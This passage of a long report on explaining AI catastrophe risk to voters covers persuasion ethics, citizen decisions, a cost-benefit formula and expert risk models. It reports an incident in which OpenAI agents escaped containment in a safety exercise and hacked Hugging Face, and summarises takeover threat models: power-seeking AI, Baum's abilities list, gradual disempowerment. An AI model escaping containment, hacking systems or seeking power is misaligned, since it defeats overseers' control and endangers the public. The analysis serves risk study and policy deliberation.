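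Yet readers of the persuasive nuclear text were more in favour of the power station than readers of the other text, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues had not asked about support for the plant beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the other had lowered it. Either way, a campaigner who needs signatures this month could take that result as a reason to choose persuasion. The loss of trust was small and would matter mainly to a sender who had to go back to the same readers later.

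Readers' expectations of the sender also matter. NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary for environmental educators, describes two small experiments by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues. In one, 57 people read either that climate scientists aim to inform or that they aim to persuade, and those who read "persuade" trusted scientists less and were less willing to act. In the other, with 114 people, a text worked best when its style matched what readers expected, so a persuasive text did well with people who expected persuasion. Samples this small are weak evidence, but the results suggest that an open campaign group loses less by persuading than a university would.

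Brown objects most to persuasion that looks like information. Her example is a leaflet saying that a drug cuts heart attacks by 25% but carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative and the second absolute, so the benefit looks bigger than it is. A leaflet on AI could mislead similarly by saying that some development doubles the chance of catastrophe, without specifying whether it rises from 10% to 20% or from one in a million to two in a million.

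Brown allows an exception in emergencies, especially when other people could suffer great harm. AI catastrophe seems to qualify, since its victims would include billions who had no part in building AI. But the exception depends on the emergency being real, and specialists disagree about whether it is. A sender who distorts the evidence because she is sure of the danger also deprives readers of the information they need to check whether she is right.

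### Campaigning on one risk while fearing another

Suppose an organisation worries most about human extinction but campaigns on children's safety because that theme moves people. Every sentence in its leaflets may be true, and its staff may care about children too. Political coalitions often include people who want the same law for different reasons.

Whether the campaign is honest depends partly on what the law would do. A mother might sign a petition for safety tests on AI after reading about a teenager's suicide. If the tests would check how chatbots respond to distressed children, she gets what she signed for, whatever else the organisation hopes to gain. But if they would only check whether a model can help to build a weapon, the organisation has used her worry to get something else. A law requiring safety tests and audits could do either, depending on how legislators write it.

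Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling stories of deaths like Adam Raine's because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They say such stories help make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be", and that people may come to think these deaths are more common than they are. The strategy benefits from this predictable false belief. A campaign could keep the story and correct the belief by saying how rare such deaths are or, if nobody knows, by saying so.

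The organisation could also print its main reason on the petition: "We want these tests to protect children, and because we think AI could escape human control." Some people who would otherwise have signed and been counted as supporters would then refuse.

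## Which decisions about AI catastrophe ordinary citizens face

For the most part, ordinary citizens can only influence other people's decisions about AI catastrophe, and only very slightly. A few companies build the systems that might cause it, and the harm would reach everyone, so nobody can remove the risk from their own home the way a householder with a high radon reading can hire a contractor to remove most of the gas. A team designing a message still has to know what choices citizens have, since a voter and a student picking a degree need different facts. In Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff make this part of the first step, in which the team asks members of the audience about their goals and options before asking scientists what they know.

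People can try to prevent a disaster or prepare to cope with it. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin point out that, with climate change, people need different information for cutting emissions than for protecting a house against floods. With AI, preparation helps only in some cases. A family can store food and masks in case someone uses AI to start a pandemic, but supplies would not help with extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People can only try to prevent those outcomes, and Americans had several ways to try in 2026.

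### Voting

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and Democrats won both chambers. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the winners were stressing the need to regulate AI. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races. But a vote for a candidate who promises to regulate AI affects the risk of catastrophe only if the candidate wins, keeps the promise and finds enough colleagues who agree. The voter is also choosing the candidate's positions on taxes, health care and other issues.

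One vote almost never decides an election. The narrowest Senate race called by mid-November was in Mississippi, where Scott Colom won by 5,611 votes out of about 944,000 for the two leading candidates, according to Higham (2026), in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*. If every result from a 95,000-vote win to a 95,000-vote defeat had looked equally likely before the election, one more vote would have raised Colom's chance of winning by about 1 in 190,000. The closest Senate race on record, in New Hampshire in 1974, had a two-vote margin after recounts. The loser challenged the result and won a new election by 27,000 votes.

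Each vote counts for more in a small city. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of roughly 12,000 people, restricted future data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, 2026, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*). But a small city's decision does little about catastrophe, because developers can build elsewhere. Many of these voters may not have had catastrophe in mind. In a poll cited by Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

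### Supporting or opposing a law

Between elections, people can tell their representatives what they think of AI bills. The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

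*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or one that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The word "match" matters to anyone weighing the bill, because a ban on systems as capable as people would cover much more, and so give up more, than a ban on systems far beyond them. Supporters could not have checked this wording when the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, because the full text had not yet been released, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

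A few hundred politicians will decide whether the bill becomes law. It was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and if that Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take over in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, although Swenson adds that he has expressed openness to more guardrails. In Maine, the legislature voted in 2026 to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state laws.

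Citizens may also have to choose between bills. In March 2026 Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would limit how much computing power companies can add, but it wouldn't directly forbid them to develop a more dangerous system with the computers they have. Someone who fears catastrophe could therefore reasonably support one bill and not the other.

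### Petitions, protest and donations

A petition can work quickly when it has legal force. In Mason, Michigan, 700 people signed a petition to overturn a city ordinance on data centres that they thought was too weak. On 16 March 2026 the council repealed it by four votes to two instead of holding a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Another local campaign submitted 1,529 signatures when it needed 1,122 valid ones. If officials accepted them all, any 400 of the signers could have chosen not to sign without changing the result. A petition to Congress has no such threshold and doesn't oblige anyone to act.

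Protest has even less certain effects. People gathered at the Wisconsin State Capitol on 12 February 2026 for a day of action on data centres, pictured in Common Dreams' (2026) report on the Port Washington vote. The protest came before the vote, but that doesn't show that it helped. One more person in a crowd makes no visible difference, though an organiser who brings a hundred people might.

Donors can pay for election campaigns or court cases. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent a lot of the AI industry's money on the midterms. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans these PACs backed lost. Republicans did badly across the country, so their losses are weak evidence that the money backfired, but they show that a large donation can fail to get a candidate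 elected.

One decision citizens face is whether to donate to groups that take AI companies to court. On 12 November, four non-profits sued five leading AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, in breach of California's unfair competition law. One of the four, the consumer group Public Citizen, announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) and takes donations from the public. A $50 gift adds a little to its budget, but the outcome depends on how a court reads the law, which the donor can't influence. A donor therefore needs to know how strong the case is and whether the group could pay for it without the gift.

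### Buying, investing and working

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Someone who paid for ChatGPT could have cancelled in protest. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, or about one part in 83 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. Cancelling does more if many customers leave together and the company knows why. Selling shares does less than cancelling, because somebody else buys them and one small sale barely moves the price.

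A few people have far more influence through their careers. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in September, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. If one engineer resigned, the company would probably hire another, so the effect of leaving would be the difference between the engineer's work and the replacement's. The same reasoning applies to a student deciding whether to study AI safety. Her contribution depends on how good she would be at it, who would otherwise get the job, and whether the research turns out to help.

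### When a fact is relevant to the decision

Under Merz's test, a fact is relevant to a decision if knowing it could change the best choice. The test applies to laws as well as to surgery. Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a law that would pause advanced AI development. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the law, r the share of p that the law removes, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the law in the same units as L.

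Without the law, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost C. Supporting the law is worthwhile if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Let the cost of the law, C, be 1 and the loss from a catastrophe, L, be 1,000. If the law removes a tenth of the danger, r is 0.1, and the law is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe, p, is above C / (r × L) = 1/100, or 1%. The table gives the law's benefit, p × r × L, which has to be more than its cost of 1.

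| Chance of catastrophe without the law | Benefit if r = 0.1 | Benefit if r = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 20 | 1 |

If r is 0.1, the voter should support the law whether p is 5% or 20%, though learning which is right might alarm or comfort her. The value of p still matters if she doesn't know whether it is above 1%, and published expert estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

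If the law removes only 0.5% of the danger, the probability of catastrophe at which it breaks even rises to 20%. A citizen who puts that probability at 5% should then oppose the law. Evidence on whether the law works can therefore matter more than the probability of catastrophe.

The voter can also calculate how much each fact is worth to her decision. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and r, independently, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.005. The averages are 12.5% and 0.0525, so the law's expected benefit is about 6.6 times its cost, and she supports it. If she learns the true p, the expected benefit becomes either 2.6 or 10.5 times the cost. She supports the law in both cases, so learning p is worth nothing to this decision. If she learns instead that r is 0.005, the expected benefit falls to 0.625 times the cost, so she opposes the law and saves 1 − 0.625 = 0.375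 of its cost. She has an even chance of learning this, so finding out r is worth half as much, about 0.19 of the law's cost.

Other decisions can depend on p. Suppose the student choosing a career thinks work on malaria would do 10 units of good, while work on AI safety would do 5 units if p is 5% and 20 if p is 20%. She needs to know p to tell which career would do more good. A leaflet for voters and a talk for students should therefore cover different things, even if the same experts check both.

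### Explaining whether a law would work

Most public argument about AI catastrophe is about p, but r is at least as hard to estimate. For a pause, r depends on whether inspectors could catch a company that continued in secret, and on what other countries did. Cappelletti reports that a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China would continue while the United States slowed down. Sanders answers that the two countries could cooperate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons, and his bill would make international agreements and export controls official policy. A voter who thinks China would never agree should have a lower r than Sanders, even if she thinks AI is just as dangerous as he does.

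A national pause on advanced AI has little precedent, so a communicator will have to admit that any estimate of r is largely guesswork. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says that experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know". For a leaflet, this could mean giving a range for r and saying which assumption makes it high or low.

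Wording can also make one of two equally effective laws seem better. Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* describes an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines for an imaginary disease with two strains. One vaccine gave complete protection against one strain, and the other gave 50% protection against both. Most people chose the first, although the overall chance of getting ill was the same. People could make the same mistake about AI laws. If misuse and loss of control were equally likely and the only dangers, a law that ended misuse and a law that halved both would each have an r of 0.5, but "ends AI misuse" sounds better. The leaflet should therefore say how much of the total danger each law would remove.

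### What the formula leaves out

Dietz (2013), in *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication*, argues that decisions always involve both facts and values, while most science communication covers only the facts. In the formula, the values are mainly in L and C. Someone who counts everyone who might live in future centuries could set L at a million instead of a thousand. With r at 0.1, the threshold for p then falls from 1% to 0.001%, and almost any risk justifies the law. Other people would find it absurd to let that number settle the matter, and many have never thought about what L should be, which no expert can look up for them. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin think that persuasion may suit recommendations that apply to everyone, such as a mandatory evacuation of a flood zone, but that choices that depend on people's preferences call for information.

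C is a single number, so it doesn't show how the losses are divided among people. A pause might reduce an investor's profit and deprive a patient of a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. A voter could think the pause is worth the total loss and still object to imposing the patient's share.

She also has to decide whom to trust. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards. Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these statements. If she believes the companies anyway, she should use a lower p, because p is the danger that remains without the law. If she distrusts the federal government, she may doubt that a new department would enforce the rules fairly, and may dislike giving it that much power even if the rules worked.

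Finally, the law could make catastrophe more likely. If a pause let a more reckless developer abroad take the lead, r would be negative. The left side of the formula would then be below zero, and no value of p could justify the law. Even someone who greatly fears AI might therefore oppose a pause.

### Whether there is anything to inform

A sceptic could object that giving citizens a leaflet about AI catastrophe is pointless, because no reader can noticeably change the outcome, whereas a householder can largely control her exposure to radon. The leaflet may only cause the undue worry that Bostrom warned of.

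The usual reply is that citizens authorise policy. Legislators can impose a pause on every company at once, which no consumer can do, but they need voters to elect them and tolerate the results. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin treat support for a climate policy as a decision in its own right. Nobody can fix the climate alone, but people still need some of the science to decide well which policies to support. Citizens face the same kind of decision when they consider whether to support a law on AI.

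Some invented figures illustrate this reply. Suppose a good law would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, a total of $34 billion. Suppose also that one vote has a 1 in 190,000 chance of deciding a Senate seat, and that the seat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes. The vote is then worth about $180 to the country and far less than a cent to the voter. She may well have reason to read the leaflet if she cares about other people, but not if she cares only about herself. If the law is a bad one, her vote for it does harm on the same scale, which is a reason to inform her as well as to encourage her to vote.

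The reply is weaker for people who have no say in these laws. A Kenyan would die in a global catastrophe as surely as a Californian, but can't vote for the US Congress. The closest she can come is to press her own government to seek or join an international agreement, so she needs to know whether there is one to join.

Many people who do have a vote won't want to study the question. In *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a US Food and Drug Administration guide written by its advisers, Noel Brewer cites a study in which one in eight women with breast cancer wanted little or no part in deciding about chemotherapy. He adds that leaving a decision to experts or other trustworthy people can be efficient, even when the stakes are that high. A voter can likewise follow a party, a union or a scientist she trusts. She then needs p and r less than she needs facts about that adviser, such as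 who pays them and how their earlier predictions turned out.

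## Drawing an expert model from published accounts of AI catastrophe

To estimate r, the share of the danger that a pause would remove, a voter needs to know how the catastrophe would happen and where a pause would interrupt it. An expert model should show both. Radon researchers could base their expert model on settled science, but a team working on AI catastrophe has to start from several published accounts that differ in form as well as content. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts and find no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

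### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke one fear about AI into six premises and gave each a probability. The fear is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals, and that these systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He has in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

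| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
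| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The premises aren't independent, but Carlsmith can multiply the probabilities because he estimated each one assuming the earlier premises are true. His 40% for premise 5, for instance, assumes that power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

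In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had called the original numbers unstable, and his low and high guesses for the premises had produced overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

The chain helps locate disagreements. Suppose a specialist accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates except the one for premise 3, which she puts at 4% because she expects ordinary training to remove most power-seeking. Her overall estimate is then 0.5%, and she and Carlsmith can see that they disagree only about premise 3.

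But the chain follows only one route, and Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives dangerous power to people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one such case, in which a small group, or even one person, seizes control of a country with the help of AI systems loyal only to them. Carlsmith also points out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. His 5% is therefore a lower bound even for the route he describes, and he would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

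### Why a longer chain gives a smaller number

Adding a step to a chain of probabilities can never raise their product. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Splitting a premise need not change the estimate, since a 40% premise might become two steps of 80% and 50%, which multiply to the same 40%. In practice, splitting pushes the estimate down because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have already happened.

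Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related objection. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but he could have asked what has to go right for humanity to become safe. Suppose safety requires five things, each 90% likely given the ones before it. The chance of safety is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of failure. Carlsmith answers a similar complaint in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* by saying that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. A team that consults experts could ask them to estimate the risk both ways and look into any large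 difference between the results.

An influence diagram avoids part of this problem because several routes can lead to the same outcome. If one route has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and an independent one has 3%, the total chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%. Adding another route raises this total, although adding a step to an existing route still lowers it. A diagram can also include decisions, whereas every link in Carlsmith's chain is a true-or-false statement.

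### Two accounts that are already diagrams

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, combined influence diagrams with a fault tree, which engineers use to trace the ways a nuclear power plant can fail. At the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. It happens only if six conditions hold:

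- an AI can, in principle, improve itself until it is superintelligent
- somebody builds an AI that can start this process
- attempts to contain it fail
- attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it doesn't adopt safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Lower down, the tree branches into alternatives. Somebody could start the process with either an AI of a new design or a digital copy of a human brain.

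Barrett and Baum label some junctions "AND/OR?" because they did not know how the branches join. For example, engineers might make an AI's goals safe by building in safeguards beforehand or by training it while it improves itself. One of these measures may be enough, or both may have to work. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. If one is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which has a probability of 9%. If both have to work, the probability of unsafe goals is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing wouldn't settle whether one is enough.

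Barrett and Baum's diagram also includes five ways to intervene: review boards that can stop dangerous projects, research on AI safety, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up, confining AI systems, and using some AI systems to restrain others. None of these is a voter's decision, but a pause law would work much like the review boards. Barrett and Baum warn that a board in one country may have no power over projects abroad and may overlook secret ones. The same two problems make r hard to estimate for a pause.

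Barrett and Baum's tree covers only self-improving AI. They also assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. This report counts permanent loss of control as an AI catastrophe, so a team that used the tree would have to add it as an outcome.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) comes closest in form to an influence diagram. Its researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI in software that accepts probability estimates. In this map, for example, whether advanced AI will pursue goals affects whether it will try to redesign itself, which affects how fast its abilities could grow. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project also built Carlsmith's argument into its model, alongside rougher estimates based on general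 experience.

An arrow in the MTAIR map shows that one factor is evidence about another, but the first doesn't necessarily cause the second. For example, part of the map deals with what human evolution suggests about intelligence. Learning more about evolution might lead a researcher to expect faster progress in AI, but no law can change how humans evolved. A team writing for voters would have to pick out the arrows that start from something people can change. It would also have to add misuse, since the map's main outcomes are a takeover by AI with the wrong goals and a slower loss of control.

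### Categories and gradual disempowerment

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort the dangers into four categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023): malicious use, AI races, organisational risks (such as accidents at a careless company) and rogue AIs. Jackson and colleagues cite the paper as an effort to describe concrete threats, but note that most such work is little help in assigning probabilities.

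The categories bring in misuse and accidents, which Carlsmith's chain omits. However, they are not four parallel routes to disaster. A race between companies kills nobody by itself, but it may lead them to skip safety tests, which makes the other dangers more likely. A team could draw this as

race between companies → skipped safety tests → loss of control

with further arrows from skipped tests to misuse and accidents. Until somebody draws such arrows, a reader can't tell that a law to slow the race might reduce several dangers at once.

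Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence that does not require any single failure. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes a similar scenario. Companies use AI to automate more and more of the economy, at first with great success. In time the economy depends so heavily on AI that removing it would cause widespread breakdowns and suffering. People then lose oversight of the systems and, eventually, access to the resources they need to survive.

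Carlsmith's chain of premises could fail to cover the gradual scenario at all. His fourth premise requires AI systems to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, but in this scenario they may spend decades doing profitable work that people asked for. A pause on developing more capable systems might also do little to prevent it, because companies could keep handing decisions to the systems they already had.

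The gradual scenario is hard to draw because it contains a loop. Reliance on AI erodes human skills, and people with fewer skills rely on AI more. Arrows in an influence diagram can't form a loop, and Jackson and colleagues note the same limit in Bayesian networks, the closely related diagrams that some AI risk researchers use. The usual solution is to give each period its own node:

reliance on AI in 2027 → human skills in 2030 → reliance on AI in 2033

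Every added period requires more estimates, so a small diagram can show only a few.

### Putting numbers on misuse and takeover

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence succeeds and by the harm it does. The method has six steps. A team chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts and estimates the risk without AI. It then picks indicators, such as an AI system's score on a hacking test, and asks experts how a given score would change the estimate for each part. Finally, it combines the answers in a simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the result.

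Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups each attempt one biological attack a year, that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of groups that try and triples their chance of success, the toll rises to 6,000, and AI accounts for 5,000 of those deaths. A law could reduce the toll by limiting who gets access to the AI system or what information they can get from it.

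Murray and colleagues intend the method to work for loss of control too, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars. They don't claim it can handle diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, so it is a poor fit for gradual disempowerment. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does trace a gradual loss of control from hazard to harm, but without numbers.

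Most current risk models treat their parts as independent, which Jackson and colleagues point out is another weakness. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Two steps that each succeed 10% of the time will both succeed 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same skill determines both. A model with ten parts has 45 such pairs to consider, which is a good reason to keep the model small.

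Baum's assessment of takeover starts from the AI systems themselves. He lists six abilities that a system might need to take over: increasing its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. He adds dangerous goals as a seventh item. His simplified equation multiplies the probability of takeover, which depends on the six abilities, by the probability that the goals are dangerous. In July 2024, Baum concluded that the language models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might require.

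He warns that these characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He also keeps the list short because a detailed account of what makes AI dangerous could help someone build it. A team drawing an expert model of biological weapons has the same worry, and may have to leave some nodes vague in the published version even if its experts know exactly what belongs there.

### The view that institutions set the pace

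Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on what society does with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

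A team could draw their view by adding factors between what AI can do and the harm that follows:

capability of AI → use by organisations → harm ← resilience of society

Resilience here includes hospitals' ability to keep working when their computers fail. Kapoor and colleagues consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as only one of many defences.

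This view concerns pace and defences, so it can't replace an account of how a catastrophe would unfold, but it could change the estimate of r. If harm depends mostly on how organisations use AI, a law on where they may use it, or money for backup systems, might remove more of the danger than a pause on development. A specialist who fears a takeover would reply that a system able to hack into other computers doesn't need an organisation to adopt it. A diagram makes it easy to see that the two sides disagree about one arrow, which would run from capability to catastrophe without passing through "use by organisations".

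### A diagram for a voter

Suppose a team wants a small influence diagram for a voter deciding whether to support a law to pause AI development. Carlsmith's chain is a convenient start because he states his premises and figures explicitly.

The team first turns each premise into a factor that can vary. Premise 3, for example, becomes the quality of safety methods, which more research could improve. But Premise 6 is mainly a judgement about how bad it would be for people to lose power permanently, so it belongs in L, the loss from a catastrophe.

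The team then has to add decisions to the diagram. Carlsmith included what people might do in his probabilities. For example, his 65% for premise 4 already allows for governments and companies reacting to early warnings. The team has to separate these reactions from the probabilities and give them their own nodes so that the voter can see where her choice matters. Her support for the law is the only decision node in the strict sense, because she can only forecast what legislators, companies and foreign governments will decide.

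| Factor | What affects it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Voter's support for the law | Her own decision | Added |
| Law in force | Voter's support, legislators' votes | Added |
| Development abroad | Law in force, foreign governments' choices | Added |
| Capability of the most advanced AI | Law in force, companies' compliance, development abroad | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Quality of safety methods | Law in force (through extra time), research funding | Premise 3 |
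| Unsafe systems in use | Capability, safety methods | Premise 4 |
| Ability to regain control | Capability, emergency planning | Premise 5 |
| AI catastrophe | Unsafe systems in use, ability to regain control | Premise 5 |
| Cost of the law | Law in force | Added |

The main path through the diagram is

voter's support → law in force → capability of AI → unsafe systems in use → AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's 5% covers futures both with and without such a law, while p in the voter's formula is the risk without one. If he had expected a 50% chance of a law that removed 90% of the risk, an overall 5% would imply a risk of about 9% without the law. The examples below use 5.1% as the risk without the law, without adjusting for this difference.

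Suppose the pause gives safety researchers enough time to lower premise 3 from 40% to 30% and changes nothing else. The product falls from 5.1% to 3.9%, so r is 25% and the law reduces the danger by 1.3 percentage points. If half the danger comes from countries that would neither pause nor use the new safety methods, r drops to 12.5% and the reduction to 0.6 points.

Other routes to catastrophe matter to the voter's decision only if the law affects them. Suppose she learns of a separate 5% danger from the misuse of existing systems, which the pause would leave unchanged. Her p almost doubles, but her r falls by about half, so p × r hardly changes. She has almost no new reason to support the law, though she has good reason to be more worried. Now suppose the pause would raise the chance of a catastrophic war from 1% to 2%, because rival powers would fight over who gets ahead. That would cut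 the law's benefit from 1.3 points to about 0.3, and someone who looked only at Carlsmith's chain would miss it.

### Testing the diagram before using it

The voter's diagram is complete enough if it includes every route that her decision could affect, for better or worse. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk. A team can still test its diagram by trying to trace published scenarios through it. Baum's gradual takeover doesn't fit the table above, which has no factor for how much people rely on AI. Forethought's coup doesn't fit either, because the table has no factor for who controls the most capable systems. Who controls them could matter a great deal if the law exempted the armed forces. The voter's diagram can leave out the misuse of existing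 systems, but a family deciding whether to store masks would need to include it in theirs.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues for searching systematically for hazards by going through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming. Instead of adding everything to the expert model, a team could use such a search as a checklist and then keep only the routes that the voter's decision affects.

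The diagram must also include a decision the reader can make, with a path of arrows from it to the catastrophe. In this diagram, an American voter can decide whether to support the law, although her support has very little influence on it. A Kenyan reader, who has no say in the law, would need a different diagram.

Researchers will use the diagram to code interviews, assigning each remark to a factor, so its terms must be clear enough that two researchers working separately would choose the same factor. They would struggle with "practically PS-aligned", Carlsmith's shorthand for a system that won't in fact seek power in unintended ways. "Meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help AI gives to someone building a weapon, is also unclear because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it comes with no measure of how much help is meaningful. If an interviewee says that engineers would "just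 pull the plug", both researchers would file that under the ability to regain control. If another says that soon nobody will know how to run anything without AI, they would find no factor for it, which is further evidence that the diagram needs one for reliance.

Finally, the diagram needs a review date, because estimates of AI risk can change quickly, unlike the half-life of radon. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in 13 months. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough and that new evidence should also trigger a review. Jackson and colleagues give examples such as the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. To notice when an assumption fails, a team has to write down the evidence for each arrow when it draws the diagram.

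Baum recommends monitoring AI systems for the characteristics on his list, one of which is hacking. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident is reason enough to redo an assessment from 2024, though it doesn't show that AI systems have the other abilities on the list. A team might schedule a review for six months ahead and bring it forward after an event like that. The team would also have to redraw the diagram if the pause became law, because voters would then be deciding whether to keep it.

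## How far AI experts disagree about the causes and the odds

A team that showed its diagram to a dozen AI specialists would hear several kinds of objection. One specialist might cross out the arrow from unsafe systems to catastrophe because she thinks engineers can always switch a system off. Another might accept every arrow but put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% rather than the team's 5%. A third might accept the arrows and the 5% but expect the danger in 2028, while the team assumed 2050. A fourth might say the team should have consulted different people.

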